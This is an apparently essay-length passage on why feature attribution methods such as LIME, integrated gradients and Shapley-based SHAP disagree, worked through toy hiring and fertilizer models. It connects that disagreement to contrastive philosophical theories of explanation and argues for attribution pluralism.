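# Contrastive and interventionist theories of explanation and the disagreement between feature attributions

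## What feature attributions measure and how they come to disagree

A feature attribution gives each input of a machine learning model a score for how much it contributed to a particular prediction. If a bank's model turns down a loan application, the bank can run an attribution method on that decision and might find that a short credit history accounts for most of it and income for very little. Researchers have proposed dozens of such methods, mainly for models too complicated to understand by reading them. The methods often disagree. Another method may rank income first for the same model and application.

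Two philosophical theories of explanation are relevant to this disagreement. According to contrastive theories, an explanation answers a question of the form "why P rather than Q?", so changing Q can change the right answer. According to interventionist theories, an explanation shows what would change the outcome. Applying either theory requires knowing what the attribution methods compute.

### Models, predictions and baselines

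A model here is a function $f$ that takes a list of features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns a number, such as a credit score or the probability of a disease. An attribution for the prediction $f(x)$ is a list $(\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d)$ with one score per feature.

Suppose a model adds 2 points for every year of work experience, and an applicant has 5 years. Experience contributed 10 points compared with someone who has none, but only 2 compared with an average applicant, who has 4 years. The input used for comparison is called the baseline, or reference, and it can be a single input or a distribution of inputs. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) argues that attribution needs a baseline because people who blame a cause for an outcome implicitly compare it with a case where the cause is absent. For an image classifier, the paper uses a black image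 as the absent case. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists other common baselines, including the population average, a random draw from the training data and a blurred copy of the image.

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. A moving company uses a model to decide whom to hire, based on two yes-or-no features: whether the applicant is male and whether the applicant lifts well. Of the applicants, 10% are women who do not lift well (0,0), 40% are men who do not lift well (1,0), and 50% are men who do (1,1). None of the women lift well. One possible model, $f_{male}$, returns 1 ("hire") for every man. Another, $f_{both}$, returns 1 only for men who lift well. The prediction to explain is the 1 that both models return for an applicant with features (1,1).

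### Five ways to score a feature

The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes a little:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

Writing $f_{both}$ as the product of its two features lets us take gradients and gives the same outputs on zeros and ones. At (1,1) the gradient is then 1 for each feature. The gradient doesn't depend on a baseline, but it measures only how the output changes very close to $x$. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a function whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, even though the output has risen from 0 at the baseline to 1.

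Occlusion takes a bigger step. It swaps one feature for its baseline value $b_i$, leaves the rest alone and records the drop in the output:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_1, \dots, b_i, \dots, x_d)$$

With (0,0) as the baseline, swapping either feature takes $f_{both}$ from 1 to 0, because both features are required for an output of 1. Each feature therefore scores 1, and the scores add up to 2, though the output differs by only 1 between the baseline and the applicant.

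LIME, the method of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, puts a simpler model in place of $f$ in the neighbourhood of $x$. The procedure makes many altered copies $z$ of the input by switching features off, runs the model on them, and fits a linear function $g$ to the outputs by minimising

$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies closer to $x$, and $\Omega$ penalizes complicated choices of $g$. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores, and they depend on the weights even in the hiring case. If all four on-off combinations count equally and there is no penalty, LIME gives each feature of $f_{both}$ a score of ½. As the weight on the copy with both features off approaches zero, each score approaches 1.

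Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, accumulate the gradient along the straight line from the baseline $b$ to the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha$$

These scores always sum to $f(x) - f(b)$. Sarpong and Commey apply the formula to the product $x_1x_2$, the same function as $f_{both}$, at the input (1,1). With the baseline (0,0), each feature gets ½. With the baseline (1,0), which in the hiring case is a man who does not lift well, being male gets 0 and lifting gets 1.

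The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. For a prediction, the players are the features. Start with none of them, add them one at a time in some order, note how much the output rises as each arrives, and average over all orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all features, $S$ is the set already present when feature $i$ is added, and $v(S)$ is the output with only the features in $S$ present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. If absent features take their values from the baseline (0,0), $f_{both}$ rises from 0 to 1 only when the second feature is added. Each feature comes second in half the orders, so each gets an attribution of ½.

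Integrated gradients gave the same ½ from that baseline, but the two methods can disagree. Suppose the function is $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the smaller of two numbers, with the baseline (0,0) and the input (1,3). Integrated gradients assign the whole difference in output to $x_1$, because it is the smaller number all along the line from baseline to input, while the Shapley value gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues remark that it "seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

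### Four Shapley attributions for one applicant

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so computing $v(S)$ requires choosing what replaces the absent features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defined SHAP, now the best-known Shapley method, by averaging the output over inputs that share the values of the present features, which makes it a conditional attribution. The paper also introduced KernelSHAP as a practical way to estimate the scores. KernelSHAP usually assumes that features are independent and draws the absent ones from the data without regard to the present ones. The result is a marginal attribution (often called "interventional" in the technical literature), which differs from SHAP's definition when features depend on one another.

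Merrick and Taly computed the exact scores for the applicant (1,1) under SHAP, KernelSHAP and two older methods, QII and IME. QII draws each absent feature separately from its own distribution. IME gives every possible input equal weight, however rare it is among real applicants. Both count as marginal attributions, but they use different baselines.

| Method | Stand-ins for absent features | $f_{male}$: male | $f_{male}$: lifting | $f_{both}$: male | $f_{both}$: lifting |
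|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | applicants who share the present features | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| KernelSHAP | all applicants | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| QII | each feature drawn on its own | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| IME | all four inputs equally | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

None of these differences comes from sampling error. For $f_{both}$, the average output over all applicants is 0.5, and both SHAP and KernelSHAP start from this value.

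If SHAP adds "male" first, the average rises by 0.056 to the average among men, which is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.556. Lifting then adds the remaining 0.444. If SHAP adds lifting first, the average rises to 1, since every good lifter is a man, and "male" then adds nothing. SHAP takes the mean over the two orders, which is 0.028 for "male" and 0.472 for lifting.

KernelSHAP does not use that link between lifting and sex. With "male" first, lifting ability is still drawn from the whole population, so the average stays at 0.5 and "male" adds nothing. Lifting then adds 0.5. With lifting first, 90% of the stand-ins are men, so the average rises by 0.4 to 0.9, and "male" adds the remaining 0.1. Averaged over the two orders, "male" gets 0.05 and lifting gets 0.45.

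For $f_{male}$, SHAP and KernelSHAP both divide 0.1, the difference between the average output of 0.9 and the applicant's output of 1. SHAP gives half of this to lifting, a feature $f_{male}$ ignores, because lifting well is correlated with being male in this population. IME's average over the four inputs is 0.5 for $f_{male}$ and 0.25 for $f_{both}$, so it divides larger differences of 0.5 and 0.75. Comparing raw scores across the table therefore mixes up the size of the difference each method divides with how the method divides it.

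People often defend Shapley methods by citing a theorem that the Shapley value is the only way to divide a payoff while satisfying a short list of attractive conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reply that so many versions are in use, with such different results, that this uniqueness becomes meaningless. The theorem determines the scores only after someone has chosen $v$.

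*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreement among a broad class of methods to how they handle interactions between features and how they handle dependence between them. Its example is the model $3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4$, where $x_2$ and $x_3$ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, $x_1$ averages 0, and $x_4$ tends to follow $x_3$. When $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_4$ all equal 1, a method that adds $x_1$ on its own, with the other features left random, gives it 0 because the positive and negative values of $x_2$ cancel, while a method that removes $x_1$ from the complete input gives it 3. $x_4$ doesn't interact with any other feature, but its attribution still varies because it is correlated with $x_3$. A method that adds $x_4$ on its own gives it 2 if the other features are drawn from their marginal distribution, and about 2.76 if they are drawn conditional on $x_4$, since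 a high $x_4$ makes a high $x_3$ more likely.

### The disagreement in practice

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The interviewees considered it disagreement when methods ranked different features at the top, ordered the top features differently, or gave the same feature opposite signs. For example, bankruptcy might count toward a loan denial under one method and against it under another. Some also compared how the methods ordered particular pairs of features, such as salary and credit score.

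They did not count differences in the scores themselves as disagreement. All but one of the 25 thought scores from different methods are not directly comparable, since LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns Shapley values. By their standards, KernelSHAP and QII agree on $f_{both}$, where both rank lifting first, while SHAP and KernelSHAP disagree on $f_{male}$.

It is not obvious why two methods that measure different quantities should rank features alike, since a ranking of people by height need not match a ranking by weight. Yet one participant, who accepted that the values differ, still insisted that "the explanations should agree on what are the most important features".

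Krishna and colleagues also ran six methods on four datasets. One dataset covered criminal defendants whom the COMPAS software had scored for their risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite order for at least some defendants. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely about which large patches mattered (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order). But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001 when the features were single pixels. In a separate online study of how practitioners settle such conflicts, 86% of responses came from practitioners who either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

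The problem persists beyond the methods of 2022. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three networks to classify chest X-rays and measured how much the highlighted image regions stayed the same through a further round of training. Under LayerCAM, InceptionV3 was the most stable, with an overlap of 0.777 against 0.699 for DenseNet201. Under Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 was the most stable, with 0.690 against 0.643 for InceptionV3. Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal, which slightly overstates it because the third network came last both times. Still, a hospital that wanted the network with the steadier explanations would choose a different one depending on which method it used.

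### Disagreeing methods and disagreeing models

All of these conflicts arise between methods applied to one model. Attributions can also conflict because they explain different models, even if those models make the same predictions for every actual applicant. For example, a third hiring model returns 1 for anyone who is male or a good lifter. It matches $f_{male}$ on every actual applicant because no women in this population lift well. KernelSHAP gives $f_{male}$ the scores 0.10 and 0, but gives the third model 0.05 and 0.05. The scores differ because KernelSHAP also evaluates the models at (0,1), a woman who lifts well, where their outputs differ.

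*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term "decision-basis multiplicity" for the possibility that models reach the same decision from different features. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how often attributions diverge when models agree on a prediction. The study trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, kept the cases on which all five gave the same prediction, and compared their Shapley attributions in pairs. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. When one of the tree-based models and the logistic regression both rated defendants in the COMPAS data high-risk, the top feature was prior convictions for the tree-based model and age for the logistic regression.

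These figures partly mix the two kinds of disagreement. Thackshanaramana used one Shapley algorithm for the trees and another, KernelSHAP, for the logistic regression, so comparisons between a tree and the regression changed the method along with the model. Pairs of tree models had an average correlation of 0.676 and mixed pairs 0.415, a gap of 0.261. When Thackshanaramana used LIME for every model, on five of the datasets, the gap shrank to 0.078. Thackshanaramana thinks it shrank because of LIME's own linear approximation. That may be right, but the difference in Shapley algorithms may also have produced part of the original gap. The tree models were all explained with the same algorithm, and the correlations between them were still well short of 1, so models that predict alike do receive different attributions fairly often.

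That problem is about which model to trust or deploy, and we can set it aside by holding the model fixed. The harder case, in the first two rows of the hiring table, has one model, $f_{male}$, and one applicant, a man who lifts well. SHAP gives his lifting half the credit for the recommendation to hire him, and KernelSHAP gives it none. Is at least one of these attributions wrong, or can both be right as answers to different questions?

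## Contrastive explanation, or why this rather than that

Two people can explain the same fact differently without either being mistaken, because people who ask "why" often leave part of the question unstated. Alan Garfinkel gave the standard example in *Forms of Explanation* (1981). A priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. That explains why he robbed banks rather than shoe shops, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leading an honest life. Sutton's reply doesn't explain that, because honest people also know where the money is.

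"Why do you rob banks?" can express either question, depending on the alternative the speaker has in mind. Philosophers call that alternative a foil. On a contrastive theory, the foil (the Q in "why P rather than Q?") is part of what needs explaining.

### The parts of a why-question

Most later work starts from Bas van Fraassen's analysis in *The Scientific Image* (1980), which identifies a why-question by its topic, contrast class and relevance relation. The topic is the fact that the questioner wants explained. The contrast class is a set of alternatives that includes the topic. The relevance relation is the relation that an answer must bear to the topic and its alternatives.

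Van Fraassen illustrates the contrast class with the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" If the alternatives are other things Adam could have done with the apple, "because he was hungry" is a fair answer. If they are other fruits, it isn't, since a pear would also have filled him up. If they are other people who could have eaten the apple, hunger is an answer only if those people weren't hungry.

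The relevance relation can vary even when the topic and the alternatives stay the same. For example, someone who asks why blood circulates through the body rather than standing still may be looking for the mechanism, which is that the heart pumps it, or the biological function, which is to bring oxygen to the tissues.

A full answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of the class, because A". Whoever gives it asserts that P and A are true, that the other alternatives are false, and that A is relevant in the required way. On this basis, van Fraassen holds that a why-question arises only if our background knowledge implies that P is true and the other alternatives are false, and doesn't rule out that some true and relevant A exists. If Adam ate both fruits, nobody can sensibly ask why he ate the apple rather than the pear. Similarly, if physics is right that nothing makes a radioactive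 atom decay in this minute rather than the next, the proper response to someone who asks why it did is to reject the question.

A true and relevant answer can still be poor. Van Fraassen judges an answer of the form "because A" by how probable A is given what we know, how far A favours the fact being explained over the alternatives, and whether a rival answer does better or makes A redundant.

An example with invented numbers illustrates favouring. Suppose that, before learning anything about Adam's appetite, we think there is a 30% chance that he eats the apple, a 30% chance that he eats the pear and a 40% chance that he eats nothing. When we learn that he is very hungry, we change these to 45%, 45% and 10%. The odds of his eating the apple rather than nothing rise from 3:4 to 9:2, while the odds of the apple against the pear stay even. His hunger therefore favours the topic, that he eats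 the apple, over his eating nothing, but not over his eating the pear.

We already know that Adam ate the apple, so we can make this calculation only by setting aside some of what we know. Van Fraassen lets the context determine both which part of our knowledge to use and what the relevance relation is. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that he puts no limit on which relations can count as relevance relations.

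### Which causes answer a contrastive question

Many philosophers think the relevant relation in explanations of events is causal. David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, held that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. That history is enormous. The causes of a car crash might include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner, each with causes of its own. If one person calls the tyre "the cause" and another blames the drink, Lewis thinks they needn't disagree about what happened. They differ over which part of the history matters for their inquiry.

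A foil narrows the choice of causes that an explanation can cite. According to Lewis's rule, an answer to "why P rather than Q?", where Q is the foil, must cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q occurred. Lewis's example was his own visit to Monash University in 1979, rather than to Oxford. The invitation from Monash explains his choice because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford. His wish to see good friends doesn't explain it, because he had good friends in both places.

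Peter Lipton argued in *Making a Difference* that this rule is too permissive. Suppose Oxford had also invited Lewis. The Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, because it caused him to go to Monash and would not have caused him to go to Oxford. But it would no longer explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. Lipton makes the same point with two men, Smith and Jones, of whom only Smith developed paresis, a late complication of untreated syphilis. If both had syphilis, Smith's syphilis does not explain why he rather than Jones developed paresis. It still passes Lewis's test, because it would never have caused paresis in Jones.

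Lipton's replacement is the Difference Condition. An answer to "why P rather than Q?" must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Smith's syphilis explains the contrast only if Jones didn't have syphilis, and the invitation from Monash explains Lewis's choice only if Oxford didn't invite him. Lipton modeled the condition on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which a scientist looks for the cause of an effect by comparing a case where the effect occurs with a similar case where it doesn't.

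Lipton's *Causation Outside the Law* (1992) gives an everyday example. The plants at the front of a house are doing badly and the plants at the back are thriving. Soil quality can't explain the difference if the soil is the same on both sides, but light can if only the back gets steady light. It doesn't matter whether steady light is unusual. The cause also doesn't have to guarantee its effect. Syphilis can explain why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis even if most people with syphilis never do.

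Lipton applies the condition to a famine in India. A farmer there blames the drought, while an official of an international food agency blames the government for failing to store grain. The drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years, when there was no drought. The lack of stored grain explains why it struck India rather than countries that had reserves. For Lipton, the farmer's and the official's interests differ in that each contrasts the famine with a different foil.

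Smith and Jones could both have fallen ill, so "Smith rather than Jones" does not pick between outcomes that exclude each other. Lipton suggests that Jones often stands in for a Smith who stayed healthy, whom we cannot observe. If we asked about that Smith directly, we would be asking how the past would have differed if the present had, which is hopelessly vague. For example, it is unclear what would have been different earlier if the winner of a race had lost. A particular foil gives us something definite to compare. Gijsbers's *Explanation and determination* (2011) distinguishes more sharply between contrasts that compare two people and contrasts between alternatives for a single event.

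The Difference Condition works best when there are two actual cases to compare, and Lipton admits that it is incomplete. For example, the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, but there is no second thermometer for which the temperature did not rise. Lipton also leaves open what to say when fact and foil differ in several causes, whether those causes work in the same direction or against each other. This is common, since most pairs of real situations differ in more than one respect.

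### Contrasts on the cause

Van Fraassen, Lewis and Lipton all attach the contrast to the thing explained, but the cause can have one too. Suppose, with invented figures again, that the risk of lung cancer is 1% for people who never smoke, 10% for people who smoke one pack a day and 20% for people who smoke two. Smoking one pack a day then raises the risk by 9 percentage points compared with not smoking, but lowers it by 10 compared with smoking two packs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* traces claims of this form, "c rather than c* causes e", to Christopher Hitchcock's work in the 1990s.

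Hitchcock, in *The Role of Contrast in Causal and Explanatory Claims* (1996), observed that philosophers had written a good deal about contrast in causal claims and a good deal about contrast in explanations, with almost no contact between the two literatures. He offered one account of both, based on the idea that causes change the probabilities of their effects. A contrast then changes which probabilities we should compare. In Hitchcock's version of 1999, to explain why p rather than q is to explain why p, given that one of the two is true. A factor a is relevant to the contrast when

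$$\Pr(p \mid a,\ p \lor q) \neq \Pr(p \mid p \lor q)$$

where the upright bar means "given" and $p \lor q$ means "p or q".

Adam's figures show how the rule works. Given that he either ate the apple or ate nothing, the probability that he ate the apple is 0.30/0.70, or about 43%. If he was also hungry, it is 0.45/0.55, or about 82%, so hunger is relevant. Given that he ate either the apple or the pear, the probability that he ate the apple is 50% whether or not we know he was hungry. In the terms of probability theory, knowing that he ate one of the two fruits "screens off" his hunger, which then gives us no further information about which one he ate. Hitchcock's *Contrastive Explanation* (2012) likewise concludes that "because he was hungry" can be true as an explanation of why Adam ate the apple rather than giving it back to Eve, but false as an explanation of why he ate the apple rather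 than the pear.

Jonathan Schaffer, in *Causal Contextualism*, adds a contrast to both the cause and the effect, so a causal claim has four places: c rather than c* causes e rather than e*. As a rough test, the claim is true if e* would have occurred had c* occurred.

Schaffer's main example is a railway switch with three settings. "Broken" sends the train down a broken track, where it derails. "Local" sends it slowly to the station, and "express" sends it there quickly. Someone sets the switch to local, and the passengers arrive slowly. The setting caused them to arrive if the alternative was broken, but not if it was express, because then they would have arrived anyway. Once the contrasts for both the cause and the effect are explicit, every version of the claim is definitely true or false.

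| Setting of the switch | Arriving slowly rather than swiftly | Arriving slowly rather than derailing |
|---|---|---|
| Local rather than express | True | False |
| Local rather than broken | False | True |

Lewis would describe these cases differently. He thinks an event has the same causes whatever anyone is asking, and the conversation only determines which of them are worth mentioning. Schaffer thinks this account is incomplete. If a forest ranger says that oxygen caused a forest fire, the other rangers deny it and say that lightning did, rather than treating the claim as true but irrelevant. They still deny it if the first ranger adds that lightning also played a part. On Schaffer's view, the rangers take oxygen for granted and so have no alternative to it in mind. Visitors from a planet without oxygen would have an alternative in mind, and could truly say that the oxygen caused the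 fire.

These arguments have some force, though Schaffer doesn't regard them as decisive. He also concedes that he cannot explain how a conversation determines two separate contrasts when the speaker just says "cause". This is a serious gap in a theory of what ordinary sentences mean, but it matters much less where people state both contrasts outright, as in the table.

Schaffer has another reason for wanting a contrast on the cause, which he takes from James Woodward, the leading interventionist. Manipulating a cause means changing it from its actual state to a particular alternative, and the effect can depend on which alternative that is.

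### Does every explanation need a contrast?

Philosophers agree that people ask "why P rather than Q?" but disagree about whether every explanation answers a question of that form. Yafeng Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, reviews the arguments and finds neither side's case complete.

Contrastivists, including van Fraassen and Garfinkel, base their argument on the ambiguity of why-questions. Someone who asks why this sample of copper burned green may want to know why it burned green rather than yellow, why it burned green rather than not burning, or why this sample burned rather than another. Each of these questions needs its own answer, so the original question has no satisfactory answer until someone specifies which is meant. Paul Humphreys and Paul Markwick object that a person might simply want to know why the flame was green, with no other colour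 in mind.

A contrastivist can reply that this person is asking why the flame was green rather than not green. But "green or not green" covers every possibility, so the supposed contrast adds nothing to the question. Shan agrees with Victor Gijsbers that the reply is ad hoc.

Non-contrastivists try to reduce contrastive questions to plain ones. One proposal is that explaining why p rather than q amounts to explaining why p and not q. Shan tests this on the 2016 American election. Only one person could become president, so "Trump won and Clinton did not" adds nothing logically to "Trump won". A majority of the electoral votes explains why Trump became president, but anyone who asks why he won rather than Clinton wants to know why he got that majority and she didn't, so an answer has to cover both candidates. David-Hillel Ruben proposed instead that we explain p and also how p prevented q.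 That fails for Smith and Jones, because Smith's illness did not protect Jones.

Lipton raises a more general objection in *Inference to the Best Explanation*. One evening he went to see the play *Jumpers* while *Candide* was on elsewhere. His taste for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it doesn't explain why he saw *Jumpers*, because it doesn't explain why he went out at all. Explaining the contrast is therefore easier than explaining the plain fact, which would be impossible if explaining a contrast always included explaining the plain fact.

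Hitchcock's analysis survives this objection because, if we may assume that Lipton went to one of the two plays, we don't have to explain why he left the house. Shan thinks it is the most promising attempt to reduce contrastive explanation to non-contrastive explanation, but doubts that it helps the non-contrastivist, since the assumption "p or q" already introduces the contrast.

Gijsbers tries to reconcile the two sides. On his view, a plain explanation of p would be a full explanation, covering every way in which p might have failed to happen, and a contrastive explanation is a fragment of it. Both kinds make sense, and the two sides disagree only about which deserves the word "explanation". Shan finds this view appealing but objects that no one could ever give the full explanation of anything, so there would be no actual non-contrastive explanations. Actual contrastive explanations also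 tend to involve several contrasts at once, and Shan wonders whether the distinction is still worth drawing.

Gijsbers seems right on the main point, that the choice of label makes little substantive difference. A non-contrastivist who follows Hitchcock still has to say that hunger explains why Adam ate rather than going without, but not why he chose the apple over the pear. The two sides can agree on every such verdict and still disagree about what the word "explanation" properly covers.

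### What the contrast leaves objective

Explanation isn't just a matter of taste, even though people with different interests accept different answers. A contrast only fixes which question someone is asking, and doesn't make any answer to that question true. The priest can choose to ask about honest living rather than shoe shops, but once he has, Sutton can't answer him by pointing to the money in banks. In the railway example, whether the passengers would have arrived swiftly under the express setting depends on the tracks, not on anyone's interests.

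Mill complained that people are capricious in choosing which of many conditions to call the cause. Schaffer replies that the caprice lies in the choice of contrasts, and that once these are given we can predict what counts as the cause. In the case of the Indian famine, the official may prefer to compare countries and the farmer to compare years. But whatever they prefer, the drought can't explain why India starved and a neighbour with the same drought did not.

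So an answer can be true and still be poor. "Setting the switch to local rather than broken saved the train from derailing" is true, but a passenger who wants to know why the journey took so long can reasonably dismiss it as useless. "Setting it to local rather than express saved the train from derailing" is false, whatever the passenger wants to know.

This argument takes the relevance relation for granted, but van Fraassen left that to context too. If he is right, two people could agree on the topic and the alternatives and still give different correct answers, as the two students of the circulation did. Christopher Pincock proposes a way to limit this in *Explanatory Relevance and Contrastive Explanation* (2018). He is a pluralist, who thinks there are many relations of explanatory relevance. He is also drawn to invariantism, the view that context plays no substantial role in fixing what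 counts as a genuine explanation. These positions look hard to combine, because something has to select one of the many relations, and context is the obvious candidate.

Pincock proposes that the contrast determines which kind of explanation is called for. If explanations always take contrasts as their objects, and contrasts come in different types, then context does little more than show which contrast the speaker means. He illustrates this with an old debate between natural theologians and defenders of natural selection over the structure of honeycombs. The type of contrast might matter there if, for example, two people ask why the cells are hexagonal rather than round. One may be comparing this comb with the one that the same bees would have built if they had worked the wax differently. The other may be comparing honeybees with bumblebees, whose cells are rounder. The first comparison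 calls for an account of how bees build, and the second for an account of how the species diverged.

The proposal is persuasive wherever a closer look reveals such a hidden difference. It is harder to apply to the blood, because the contrast seems to be "circulating rather than standing still" whether the answer cites the heart or the oxygen. Pincock could reply that there are two types of contrast here too, one between physical states of a body and one between ways an organism might have evolved. He would then need a way to distinguish the types that doesn't depend on which answer we want, or "type of contrast" will just be a new name for the relevance relation. If he has one, two people who fully state the same contrast and still give incompatible answers can't both be right. Otherwise, van Fraassen's third component is still needed, and they may both be right because they are looking for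 different kinds of relevance.

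## The pluralist view that disagreeing attributions answer different questions

Sutton's answer did not conflict with the one the priest wanted, because the two answered different questions. Attribution pluralism holds that feature attributions can also answer different questions, so two lists of scores for one prediction can disagree and both be correct.

A question about a prediction can contrast the input with a baseline and the output with a foil, which is another result the model could have given. Suppose a bank's model sorts loan applications into "approve", "reject" and "refer to a human". To explain a rejection, the bank can use everyone who applied as the baseline, or only the people it approved. It can also explain why the model rejected the application rather than approving it, or rather than referring it. Each choice can change which scores are correct.

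### One feature with opposite signs

Even a model with one feature can produce attributions with opposite signs. Take

$$f(x) = 3x - 2x^2$$

at $x = 1$, where $x$ might be the amount of fertilizer on a field and $f(x)$ the predicted gain in its harvest. The gain is 0 without fertilizer, reaches a peak of 1.125 at $x = 0.75$, and has fallen back to 1 at $x = 1$. Against a baseline of 0, the fertilizer gets an attribution of $f(1) - f(0) = +1$. The gradient is $3 - 4x$, which at $x = 1$ is −1.

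A farmer can accept both scores. The fertilizer explains why the model predicts a gain of 1 rather than no gain, and a little more of it would lower the prediction. The scores conflict only if we read both as estimates of a single quantity, the fertilizer's contribution.

Other baselines give results between these two. For a baseline $b$, the difference in output per unit of fertilizer is

$$\frac{f(1) - f(b)}{1 - b} = 1 - 2b$$

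This is +1 at $b = 0$ and 0 at $b = 0.5$, and it approaches −1 as $b$ approaches 1. The gradient is the limit of this comparison as the baseline approaches the input.

The same goes for the function from Sundararajan and colleagues that rises and then stays flat. Its gradient of 0 on the flat part correctly describes the effect of small changes there, but it is a mistake to read it as the feature's share of the whole rise. Sarpong and Commey list such cases as failures of gradient methods. They also say that these failures occur when someone uses a method for a question it was not designed to answer, which is close to the pluralist's diagnosis.

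Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) developed a general version of this idea in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* They showed that eight popular methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and integrated gradients, approximate the model around the input with a simpler function. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they cover and in how they measure the approximation's error.

In the fertilizer model, the slope of a straight line fitted to $f$ by least squares depends on the neighbourhood. It is +1 for amounts from 0 to 1, 0 for amounts from 0.5 to 1, and −1 for a narrow band around 1. Han and colleagues also proved that no method gives the best approximation in every neighbourhood. The tangent at $x = 1$ predicts a gain of 0.9 at $x = 1.1$, close to the model's 0.88, but it predicts a gain of 2 for a field with no fertilizer. The straight line through the model's outputs at 0 and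 1 gives the correct gain for the unfertilized field, but it predicts 1.1 at $x = 1.1$, missing the decline.

### A marginal attribution as an average of answers

It is harder to say what question a Shapley method answers when it compares the input with a whole population. Merrick and Taly proved that every marginal attribution breaks down into comparisons with single references.

Start with a single reference $r$, and write $z(x, r, S)$ for the hybrid input that takes the features in $S$ from $x$ and the rest from $r$. The value of $S$ is then

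$$v_r(S) = f\big(z(x, r, S)\big) - f(r)$$

and the Shapley values of $v_r$ divide the difference $f(x) - f(r)$ among the features. A marginal attribution draws the reference $R$ at random from some distribution and averages over the draws:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_R\big[v_R(S)\big]$$

The Shapley value is a weighted sum of the differences $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. Its weights $w_S$ depend only on how many features there are and how many are in $S$, so they are the same for every reference. We can therefore take the average last instead of first:

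$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_S w_S\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_R\big[v_R(S \cup \{i\})\big] - \mathbb{E}_R\big[v_R(S)\big]\Big) = \mathbb{E}_R\big[\phi_i(v_R)\big]$$

In words, a marginal attribution is the average of the attributions against each reference, weighted by how often that reference comes up.

We can check this with the second hiring model, $f_{both}$, which recommends only men who lift well. The applicant is one of them. For each of the four possible references, we can work out how the scores divide between being male and lifting well.

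| Reference | Attribution (male, lifting) | Weight in KernelSHAP | Weight in QII | Weight in IME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman who does not lift well (0,0) | (½, ½) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Woman who lifts well (0,1) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Man who does not lift well (1,0) | (0, 1) | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Man who lifts well (1,1) | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Weighted average | | (0.050, 0.450) | (0.075, 0.475) | (0.375, 0.375) |

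For KernelSHAP the sum is

$$0.1 \times (½, ½) + 0.4 \times (0, 1) + 0.5 \times (0, 0) = (0.05, 0.45)$$

which matches the scores that Merrick and Taly computed directly. The other two columns also reproduce their results.

This is the strongest evidence for pluralism about these three methods. They agree completely on each of the four comparisons, and their final scores differ only because they give the comparisons different weights. (The proof does not extend to conditional attributions such as SHAP's, where the stand-ins change with the set of features already present. A pluralist has to defend those separately.)

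The average roughly answers "why did the model return 1 rather than its average output?", which few people would think to ask. Half of KernelSHAP's references are other men who lift well, and the model recommends them too, so there is no difference to explain. To explain why the model recommended this applicant rather than rejecting him, the relevant references are the people it rejected. One in five of those is a woman and four in five are men who do not lift well. The attribution is then 0.2 × (½, ½) + 0.8 × (0, 1) = (0.1, 0.9). These scores add up to 1, the full difference between a recommendation and a rejection. In this case the narrower question doubles both scores, so their proportions stay the same.

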